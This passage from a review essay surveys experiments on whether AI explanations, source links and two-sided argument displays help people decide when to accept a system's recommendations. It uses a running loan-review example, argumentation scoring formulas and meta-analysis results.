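In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 adults in the United States answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Each participant saw every combination, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

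| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any help, participants found the wrong answers more believable, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations for right answers averaged 5.52, and those for wrong answers averaged 5.51. Much as with system B, readers evidently could barely tell which arguments led to a false conclusion.

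The explanations also made people less curious, and a reviewer who doesn't ask questions is unlikely to find out about the car loan. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time if it also gave an explanation.

Still, persuasion does not easily explain everything in the table. Agreement with right answers rose by 11 points and agreement with wrong ones by less than five, so overall accuracy went up slightly. Kim and colleagues did not report a statistically clear difference between the two increases, so it is hard to say whether the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only made them agree more.

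Sources worked differently, on their own increasing agreement with right answers by six points and reducing agreement with wrong ones by ten. They gave participants something outside the argument to compare it with, as bank statements do for the electrician's reviewer. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened one and 24.2% if they had not, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which a deployed system can't guarantee.

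An explanation partly undid the benefit. When participants had sources and Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised their agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

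This supports part of the argument for checkability, since some people noticed the contradiction and used it. But the contradiction was about as easy to check as a mistake in prose can be, and seven in ten people still accepted the answer. The comparison is also loose, because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

Reasons do not always increase agreement. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, a 2025 study, examined explanations from software that predicts how a business process will turn out. Rule-based explanations made no significant difference to agreement, and feature attributions reduced it, mainly when the system's accuracy was low. Neither format changed how confident people were. A list of weights may be less persuasive than a paragraph because the reader has to work out how the factors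 fit together, though the study did not test this. The evidence for a persuasive effect is strongest for explanations in connected prose, the form language models produce most readily.

### When persuasion improves decisions

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this and reply that persuasion is useful when people resist good advice. Theta was wrong half the time, which is a harsh test. If it had been right in 80% of cases and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have raised the share of correct decisions from 58% to 66%, by the accuracy formula. People would probably behave differently with a better assistant, but the general argument is sound. Kim and colleagues also note that when a model is much more accurate than its users, leaving out explanations can lower overall accuracy.

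However, if explanations convinced reviewers to accept every recommendation, the reviewers would be only as accurate as the system, and the lender would gain nothing from employing them. Reviewers are there to catch the system's errors, and explanations that persuade them whether or not the recommendation is right make them less likely to do so. It would be better to persuade reviewers only when they are likely to reject good advice.

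Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with lay people answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw a simulated assistant's recommendation and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

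When doctors disagreed with the assistant, their trust in it strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write a short supporting explanation for each possible answer, and showed it only to people whose last trust rating was below 5. In another experiment, they gave people whose trust was above 8 a counter-explanation with one or two reasons the recommendation might be wrong. The table shows the changes at moments of low or high trust, compared with participants who received no explanations. The ranges cover the science and diagnosis tasks.

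| Explanation shown | Change in errors of reliance | Change in decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, when trust was low | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, when trust was high | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

Showing supporting explanations on every problem worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. In one version of the science task, it also increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations exposed participants to many misleading ones, and that participants then stopped believing the good ones.

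In a further experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, replaced the simulated assistant and adapted its explanations to both low and high user trust. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4%, compared with 65.1% without explanations, and over-reliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4%. Each group had only 30 people.

These results are the best evidence that persuasion can be put to good use, but the groups are harder to compare than random assignment suggests. Trust changed during the session, partly in response to the explanations, so the moments of low trust in one group may not match those in another. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could decide. Delay alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in a separate test a 10-second message claiming that the assistant was thinking did not reduce under-reliance. However, that message came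 before the recommendation, whereas the 15-second wait came after it.

A lender would find the method hard to copy. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from a participant's behaviour and the assistant's record, and none reliably detected low or high trust, so the software would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which tied their trust somewhat to the assistant's performance, but lenders can't provide that feedback for refused applicants.

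## The view that a system should present arguments on both sides

The reviewer of the electrician's loan application reads that repayments would take 48% of an irregular income. Even if that reason is accurate, she has to find the case for approval herself, and she may not look for one if the reason persuades her. Some researchers therefore want systems to show arguments on both sides, but they disagree about whether the system should also give a recommendation. Some would withhold it and let the reviewer weigh the arguments. Others would have the system compute it from the arguments by a transparent procedure, so that correcting an argument also changes the result.

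### Evidence without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that tools should give people evidence for and against their options without recommending one, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He illustrates it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the advice. Miller thinks most explanation tools resemble Bluster, and he wants tools that work like the other friend, Prudence. She asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you raise, but never tells you which to choose.

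Miller argues that experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation disrupts this by fixing their attention on one option, and the explanation then gives only the evidence in its favour. A reviewer who prefers another option gets no help in testing it. Miller cites J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers would benefit most from seeing evidence against the option they currently favour.

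Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most plausible of seven diagnoses without choosing among them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. A similar tool for loans would show the electrician's reviewer both the 48% and the car loan that is about to end, if the lender's data included the date of the last payment.

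Miller recommends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. Consumer lending doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a refusal matters a great deal to the applicant but the reviewer has many files to get through. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence of what people would want at work, and Miller expects tools that present both sides to be less popular with users because they demand more effort.

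### Computing a verdict from opposed arguments

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the verdict but making it contestable, which means that a person can inspect and revise the reasoning. In its medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. The doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the argument that the drug treats the condition well. The system then recomputes the result and may advise against the drug.

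Recomputing requires specifying exactly how arguments combine. In this line of work, each argument in a framework has attack and support links to other arguments and a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before those links are considered. A fixed rule then computes final strengths, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports.

One such rule, DF-QuAD, first combines all the attackers of an argument into a single number. If their strengths are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined attack is

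*A* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ).

The supporters combine in the same way into *S*, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. An argument with base score *b* then has the final strength

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if the attack is at least as strong as the support, or

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if the support is stronger.

The argument's score therefore moves from its base score towards 0 or 1. The difference between attack and support determines what fraction of that distance it moves.

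Suppose a bus driver applies for a loan. The claim "approve" has a base score of 0.5, and the lender approves any loan whose final score is above 0.5. His steady income supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and past arrears on his credit file attack it with a strength of 0.7. The attack is slightly stronger, so the system recommends refusal. The reviewer then discovers that the arrears belong to another man with the same name. She adds this as an attack on the arrears argument and scores it at 0.9.

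| Step | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" at first | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) | 0.45 (refuse) |
| Arrears after the reviewer's objection | 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.07 |
| "Approve" after the objection | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.07) | 0.765 (approve) |

The reviewer removes most of the case against approval without arguing for it directly, and the steady income is then enough for approval. The first verdict was close. Any objection to the arrears with a score above about 0.14 would have reversed it, because their score only had to fall below 0.6.

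The rule can overstate the combined strength of two arguments that rest on the same fact. Suppose that before the reviewer intervened, the system had listed the bus driver's income twice, once as a regular salary and once as money arriving every month, each with a strength of 0.6. The combined support would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and "approve" would rise to 0.57. The lender would approve the loan without having learned anything new about him. DF-QuAD counts every argument as separate evidence, so somebody has to check that the arguments are separate.

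### Arguments from a language model, verdict from a formula

Researchers used to build argumentation frameworks largely by hand, which limited their use. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave most of this work to a language model. Their system judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
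2. A separate prompt asks the model how confident it is in each argument, and its answers become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The third step does not use the language model, so the verdict always follows from the displayed arguments and scores, and anyone can check it by redoing the sum. With a model's ordinary written reasoning, the verdict is not guaranteed to follow from the stated reasons.

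Freedman and colleagues also proved that a correction cannot move the result in the wrong direction. Adding an argument for a claim, or raising the score of an existing one, never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same for an argument against it never raises the claim's strength. A correction may have no effect, however. If one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, a second adds nothing. In one example, the system had wrongly labelled a claim false because of a fallacious argument against it, and lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the label to true.

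None of this ensures that the arguments are true or the scores sensible. If a language model had written the case against the bus driver, nothing would show why it scored the arrears at 0.7 rather than 0.55, a score at which the system would have recommended approval from the start. The proof also holds for mistaken corrections. A reviewer who had already decided to approve could get that result by entering a weak objection and scoring it at 0.9.

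Relying only on the arguments also made GPT-4o less accurate. On 500 medical claims, it was right 85% of the time when asked directly. When every claim started at a neutral base score of 0.5, accuracy was 74% with one layer of arguments and 76% with two. Accuracy rose to 83% and 80% when GPT-4o also set the base score, but that score is the model's own opinion of the claim, and none of the displayed arguments explains it. If the model had started the bus driver's "approve" at 0.9, the same two arguments would have left it at 0.81, and the arrears would hardly have mattered. Some smaller models were no less accurate with arguments. On claims based on common misconceptions, Mixtral scored 81% with one layer of arguments and its own base score, compared with 77% when asked directly.

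A language model that scores each case separately may also treat the same fact differently from case to case, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the debt ratio in the paired loan applications. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a partial remedy, a system called ArgEval. It builds its frameworks once, from policy documents, and attaches to each argument a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the language model only extracts the relevant facts, and the software drops any argument whose condition is not met. Arrears would then have the same score for every applicant unless a written condition distinguished between them.

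Corrections to ArgEval's shared frameworks also carry over to later cases. In a case study, contesting the result for a single patient substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken correction would carry over too, so a lender would need to control who can make corrections.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They built frameworks for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines and applied them to 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped to write and review the rules that set the correct answers. Depending on the language model and the settings, between 44% and 88% of ArgEval's scores matched those answers. When asked directly, the two language models matched them 86% and 88% of the time. The criteria for a match were generous, which makes the 44% result look worse. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the results vary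 so much because any flaw in a shared framework affects every patient.

### Decisions made with both sides in view

These accuracy figures describe systems working alone. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested whether two-sided evidence helps people. They asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. A statistical model was right about six of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw no prediction, only evidence for and against each of the three prices, which is the approach Miller proposes.

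The display gave each feature of a house a weight for each price:

weight = log [*P*(feature | this price) / *P*(feature | other prices)].

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the one in Bayes' rule. If a good location is three times as common among expensive houses as among the rest, it has a positive weight for "high", while a feature that is rarer among expensive houses has a negative weight. The weights resemble a feature attribution more than an argument, but they cover every option.

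| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Average completion time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The answers of people who saw evidence on all three prices matched correct predictions 22 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. The gap was about eight points for people who saw the prediction and about five for people who saw only the evidence behind it. The first group also gave better probability estimates. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.27, compared with 0.29 and 0.30 for the other two groups.

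Over-reliance fell by about 20 points when people weren't shown the prediction, whether or not they saw evidence on the other prices, so the reduction seems to come from withholding the recommendation. The two-sided evidence helped when the model was right, by making it easier for people to reach the correct answer without being told it. The experiment had no group that saw only a recommendation and no group that got no help, so it can't show whether two-sided evidence is better than either. In the groups that never saw the prediction, some answers must have matched it by coincidence.

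In a follow-up, 95 people did the same task and explained their choices. Some of those with two-sided evidence noticed that two prices had almost equal support, a sign of uncertainty that a single prediction would not have shown. But for one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price, so seeing both sides does not protect people when the evidence itself is misleading.

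An earlier experiment got the opposing case from a second model. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati asked 178 lay people whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The main model was wrong about eight of them. Its explanations consisted of highlighted words from the review. Participants saw one of four displays:

- the main model's prediction alone
- the prediction with the words that supported it
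- the prediction with words on both sides, as weighed by the main model
- the prediction with its supporting words, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words behind that

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001) or people who saw both supporting and opposing words from the main model (p = 0.009). The second comparison is discouraging for systems that take the pros and cons from a single model, as argumentative language models usually do.

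Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that dissent did more than make people disagree indiscriminately, which would have reduced accuracy. But as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the change could have been too small to detect. Each group had only about 45 people, and if dissent made them 15 percentage points less likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, accuracy would fall by only three points. The dissenting display also contained a second verdict, and people may have responded to that more than to the highlighted words.

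A third experiment tested explanations of a system's uncertainty that presented evidence on both sides. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 lay people eight claims to fact-check. A language model labelled each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was right about half of them. Participants chose between using the label and doing more research. One group also read why the model had reached its verdict. Another read which passages in the source documents agreed or conflicted, and how this raised or lowered the model's certainty. Everyone could open the two source documents in the same window.

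| Explanation | Used the label when it was right | Used the label when it was wrong | Rated helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the label and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but the differences in how often they used the labels were not statistically significant. Those who read about the uncertainty used wrong labels slightly less often, though this could be chance, and they also used correct labels slightly less often.

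The source documents may have made the explanations less important. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most of those who used the fictitious assistant Theta never clicked a link. The documents were one click away, and participants had up to five minutes per claim. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. The explanations apparently saved some reading without making decisions measurably worse. However, participants could choose "do more research" without having to do it afterward, as a professional would.

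### Physicians' ratings of argumentative explanations

Some studies of argumentative explanations ask experts only for their opinions. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) recruited eight physicians from two epilepsy departments. Each read ten reports of real patients who had briefly lost consciousness and decided whether the cause was an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. They then rated three written explanations of each diagnosis. One gave two symptoms that supported the diagnosis, another described changes that would have led to a different one, and the third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives.

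The physicians rated the simple list of supporting symptoms as the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They mostly said they would not use any of the three kinds of explanation to explain a case to a colleague. Yet they often ruled out alternatives when explaining their own diagnoses. In interviews, they objected that they had no information about the system's reliability and that it gave the same kinds of explanation for every case, however simple or ambiguous the case.

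These ratings don't show whether the explanations would improve a diagnosis. The physicians had already given their own diagnoses, and in eight of the ten cases every physician was correct. The explanations that ruled out alternatives were also one-sided in Miller's sense, because they supported the system's diagnosis by arguing against the alternatives. No physician saw the best argument for another diagnosis, so the low ratings provide little evidence about evaluative AI.

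### Reading time, false balance and the lost verdict

One objection to two-sided displays is that they take longer to read. Five extra minutes on each of forty files would add more than three hours. The house-price experiment found no difference in time, but its participants looked at weights for six features, which are much quicker to read than paragraphs. Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, argues that the effort can be worthwhile in fields like medicine and law, where people are accountable for their decisions and have time to explore the options.

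A lender could save time by showing both sides only for close calls, such as the bus driver's 0.45, but would then risk missing serious mistakes that make a case look clear. If the system had scored the other man's arrears at 0.95, "approve" would have come out at 0.325, and the reviewer might never have seen the arguments. Another possible trigger is the user's trust. In experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason reduced over-reliance by showing counter-arguments only to people whose trust was high.

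Two columns of similar length can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one. A language model can write a plausible paragraph for almost any conclusion, and researchers can produce dissenting predictions almost as easily. The two models in the hotel experiment disagreed about only 10% of the reviews in the test set, so Reingold and colleagues looked for ways to create disagreement about the rest. When they trained a model on 320 reviews plus the one in question, labeled with the opposite answer, it gave that answer 91% of the time and was still 84% accurate overall. If a model can be trained to disagree with nearly any prediction, its disagreement is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong.

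Defenders of two-sided displays can reply that the two sides don't have to look equally strong. The house-price display marked how strongly each feature counted, and argumentation frameworks give every argument a score. Freedman and colleagues also instruct their language model to write nothing if it can't find a convincing argument for one side. These measures help only if the model's estimates of strength are accurate, and for the misjudged house, the model's weights led everyone to the wrong answer.

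The strongest practical reason to keep the recommendation is that it may be more accurate than the reviewer. In the house-price experiment, replacing the prediction with two-sided evidence reduced over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6 points. This was a net benefit when the model was wrong half the time. The table applies the accuracy formula to a two-option decision with the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

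| The system is right in | Correct decisions with the recommendation and its evidence | Correct decisions with two-sided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 54% | 61% |
| 80% of cases | 71% | 70% |
| 90% of cases | 77% | 73% |

If people's behaviour stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the system was right in about 76% of cases. A lender might still accept slightly lower accuracy if it avoided the expensive errors.

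Argumentation systems avoid the loss by showing a verdict along with the arguments. But this restores the recommendation Miller wanted to remove, and in the house-price experiment, just hiding the prediction produced nearly all of the fall in over-reliance.

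## How much explanations add to a bare recommendation

Researchers have now run enough experiments to estimate how much explanations improve accuracy over a bare recommendation, and the average gain is very small. The three views lead to different expectations. If reasons make a recommendation checkable, reviewers who see them should decide noticeably better than reviewers who see only the recommendation. If reasons mainly persuade, any gain should be small and should come from reviewers accepting more recommendations. Supporters of two-sided displays would also expect little from the usual explanation, because it gives only the case for the recommendation.

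### The average gain

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases and every answer was either right or wrong. People with explained recommendations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; about 4,600 participants), but outperformed people with bare recommendations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants). Most of the benefit evidently comes from the recommendation. The two comparisons draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate of the recommendation's own effect.

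The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between participants. Dividing differences in accuracy by it lets a meta-analysis combine easy tests with hard ones. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so 0.52 is about six points and 0.09 is about one, or one more correct decision in every hundred. With an effect of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who got the explanation would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who didn't only about 52% or 53% of the time.

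The conversion to points is approximate, because much of the variation in scores on a short test comes from luck. The used-car participants judged only 16 listings each, and chance alone would spread their scores by about 12 points. If they had judged hundreds, their scores would have varied less, and the same one-point gain would have counted as a larger effect.

An effect of 0.09 is also hard to detect. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per display to have an 80% chance of finding it, and many experiments have fewer than 100, so we should expect contradictory results. An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no effect of explanations beyond predictions alone. Haag attributes this to the paper covering only nine articles.

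The effect varies somewhat between settings, and a small average could combine large benefits in some with large harms in others, but a few results account for most of the variation. When Haag removed five unusual results, the estimate barely moved (0.10), while the share of variation not explained by sampling error fell from 50% to 15%.

### Study quality and type of explanation

Haag also used RoB 2, a tool for judging randomised trials, to rate each study's risk of bias. The rater answers set questions about how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned treatment, whether data were missing, how they measured the outcome and whether they reported results selectively. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating. Haag rated seventeen studies as low risk, twelve as raising some concerns and four as high risk. Many papers did not describe how they assigned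 participants or check that the groups were alike at the start. Haag overrode the algorithm only when a study's sole fault was the lack of a published plan, and rated those studies as low risk.

The table gives the gain over a bare recommendation, with a conversion to percentage points on the used-car scale.

| Studies | Gain in standard deviations | Rough gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 1.0 |
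| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.2 |

The studies at high risk of bias found the largest gains from adding explanations, and the gain in the low-risk studies was not statistically different from zero. Only four studies were high-risk, which is few to base a pattern on, but without them the overall estimate drops to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) also includes zero. By contrast, the benefit over no help at all was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

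The effects of the different types of explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Counterfactuals, which describe changes to the case that would have reversed the recommendation, had a slightly negative estimated effect, but the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be clearly harmful or more useful than the average explanation. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type may help in one experiment and hinder in another. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well the forms suited the tasks.

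None of the three types is an argument in Toulmin's sense. The pool has no category for rule traces, justifications or opposed arguments, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. Supporters of argument-style explanations can fairly object that most of these experiments tested something weaker.

The pool also excludes tasks in which people estimate a number, and studies that gave explanations only after the decision. Haag measured only accuracy, so a gain could come from catching errors or just from accepting more recommendations. Some of the bare recommendations came with a confidence score, which may have made them harder to improve on.

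### People and systems together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it compares experiments that had explanations with different experiments that did not.

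Whether the person or the system was better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the system's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

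Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. When people also learned the right answer after each case, the combination scored 0.30 above, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback might teach people which explanations to believe, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied the feedback at random. A lender also could not provide such feedback for applicants it refused.

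Results for generative AI are slightly more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, conducted a meta-analysis of 420 papers that AI agents searched and coded. The gain from working with AI, compared with working alone, was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Because the baseline was people with no help, the result doesn't isolate what the explanation added. Experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks.

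### Experiments that separate the explanation from the recommendation

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* isolates the effect of an explanation by showing it after the AI's answer. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a paragraph from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced a different model.

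| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

When the AI was wrong, reading the explanation did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 33.7%. The sample is tiny, and people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their answer again. A second experiment avoided repeated answers by giving each of 100 students one display from the start. Accuracy was 24.6% with no help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding a paragraph, a heat map or a list of probabilities made no significant difference.

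In contrast, a third experiment found that explanations helped a lot. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a version of ChatGPT that was right on six of them. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its written reasons scored 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. As supporters of checkable reasons would hope, the students who read the reasons accepted more of its right answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

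It matters that this result came from arguments, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test each step of the reasoning, whereas someone reading a description of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes. A loan file may not contain the fact that defeats the argument. Still, explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so being able to check an argument is apparently not enough. Each group had 20 people, and the gain is far above the average in Haag's pool, so it needs to be replicated before a designer relies on it.

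In the used-car experiment, explanations modestly raised appropriate reliance, which in that experiment is the share of correct decisions. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when people saw one overall recommendation, and 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. The combined effect was statistically significant in the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance (p = 0.025).

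The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from participants agreeing with the system more often. Averaged over both comparisons, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which added about 3.5 points to accuracy. Participants also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, which lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. Agreeing more could improve accuracy because participants overrode the system in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes.

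### When an explanation can help

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve a decision. They begin with an ideal reasoner who knows how every possible file relates to the right answer. Software computes the explanation from the file and the recommendation, so the ideal reasoner could have worked it out already. If *R* is the best expected result that someone can achieve with a given set of information, then

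*R*(file, recommendation, explanation) = *R*(file, recommendation).

An explanation is therefore useful only to a reviewer who doesn't get everything she could from the file. It has to give her new, usable information about the right answer, either directly or by drawing her attention to something she overlooked. An explanation that mentions the date of the electrician's last car payment could change her decision if she overlooked that date in the file, but no explanation computed from the file can supply a date the file doesn't contain.

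Guo and colleagues use three quantities to measure how much an explanation adds. Suppose a lender would be right about 70% of applicants if it approved everyone, and about 85% if it made perfect use of their files. The first quantity is the 15-point difference, which is the most that information about individual applicants can contribute. The second is the most an explanation can add to a bare recommendation, which is three points if reviewers with only the recommendation already reach 82%. The third is how much the explanation does add when real reviewers use it, which only an experiment can measure. A lender that measured the first two before building explanations might find they were not worth the effort.

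Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies to test the idea. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one study, and whether reviews of books and beers were positive in the other.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words that influenced the model | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
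| Tone of book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Tone of beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People are poor at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, which left plenty for explanations to add. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable, and in the study of that task, nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure.

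The result for random highlighting fits this account poorly. Random highlighting gave no information about which reviews were fake, yet it produced most of the gain that real highlighting did. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully and so get more out of the text. Or perhaps it persuaded them by making the recommendation look better supported, since people who are bad at a task gain by agreeing with a system that is good at it. The accuracy figures alone can't separate these two possibilities, so the account is better at predicting where a gain is possible than at explaining how it happens.

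Guo and colleagues also dispute Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify a recommendation. A warning that the system is often wrong about self-employed applicants would not let the reviewer verify the recommendation about the electrician, but it might rightly make the reviewer more careful. The two positions are closer than they seem. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an ideal reasoner would have learned nothing new from the drawn route, but it helped real people because finding the exit themselves would have taken much longer.

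### Explanations that people barely read

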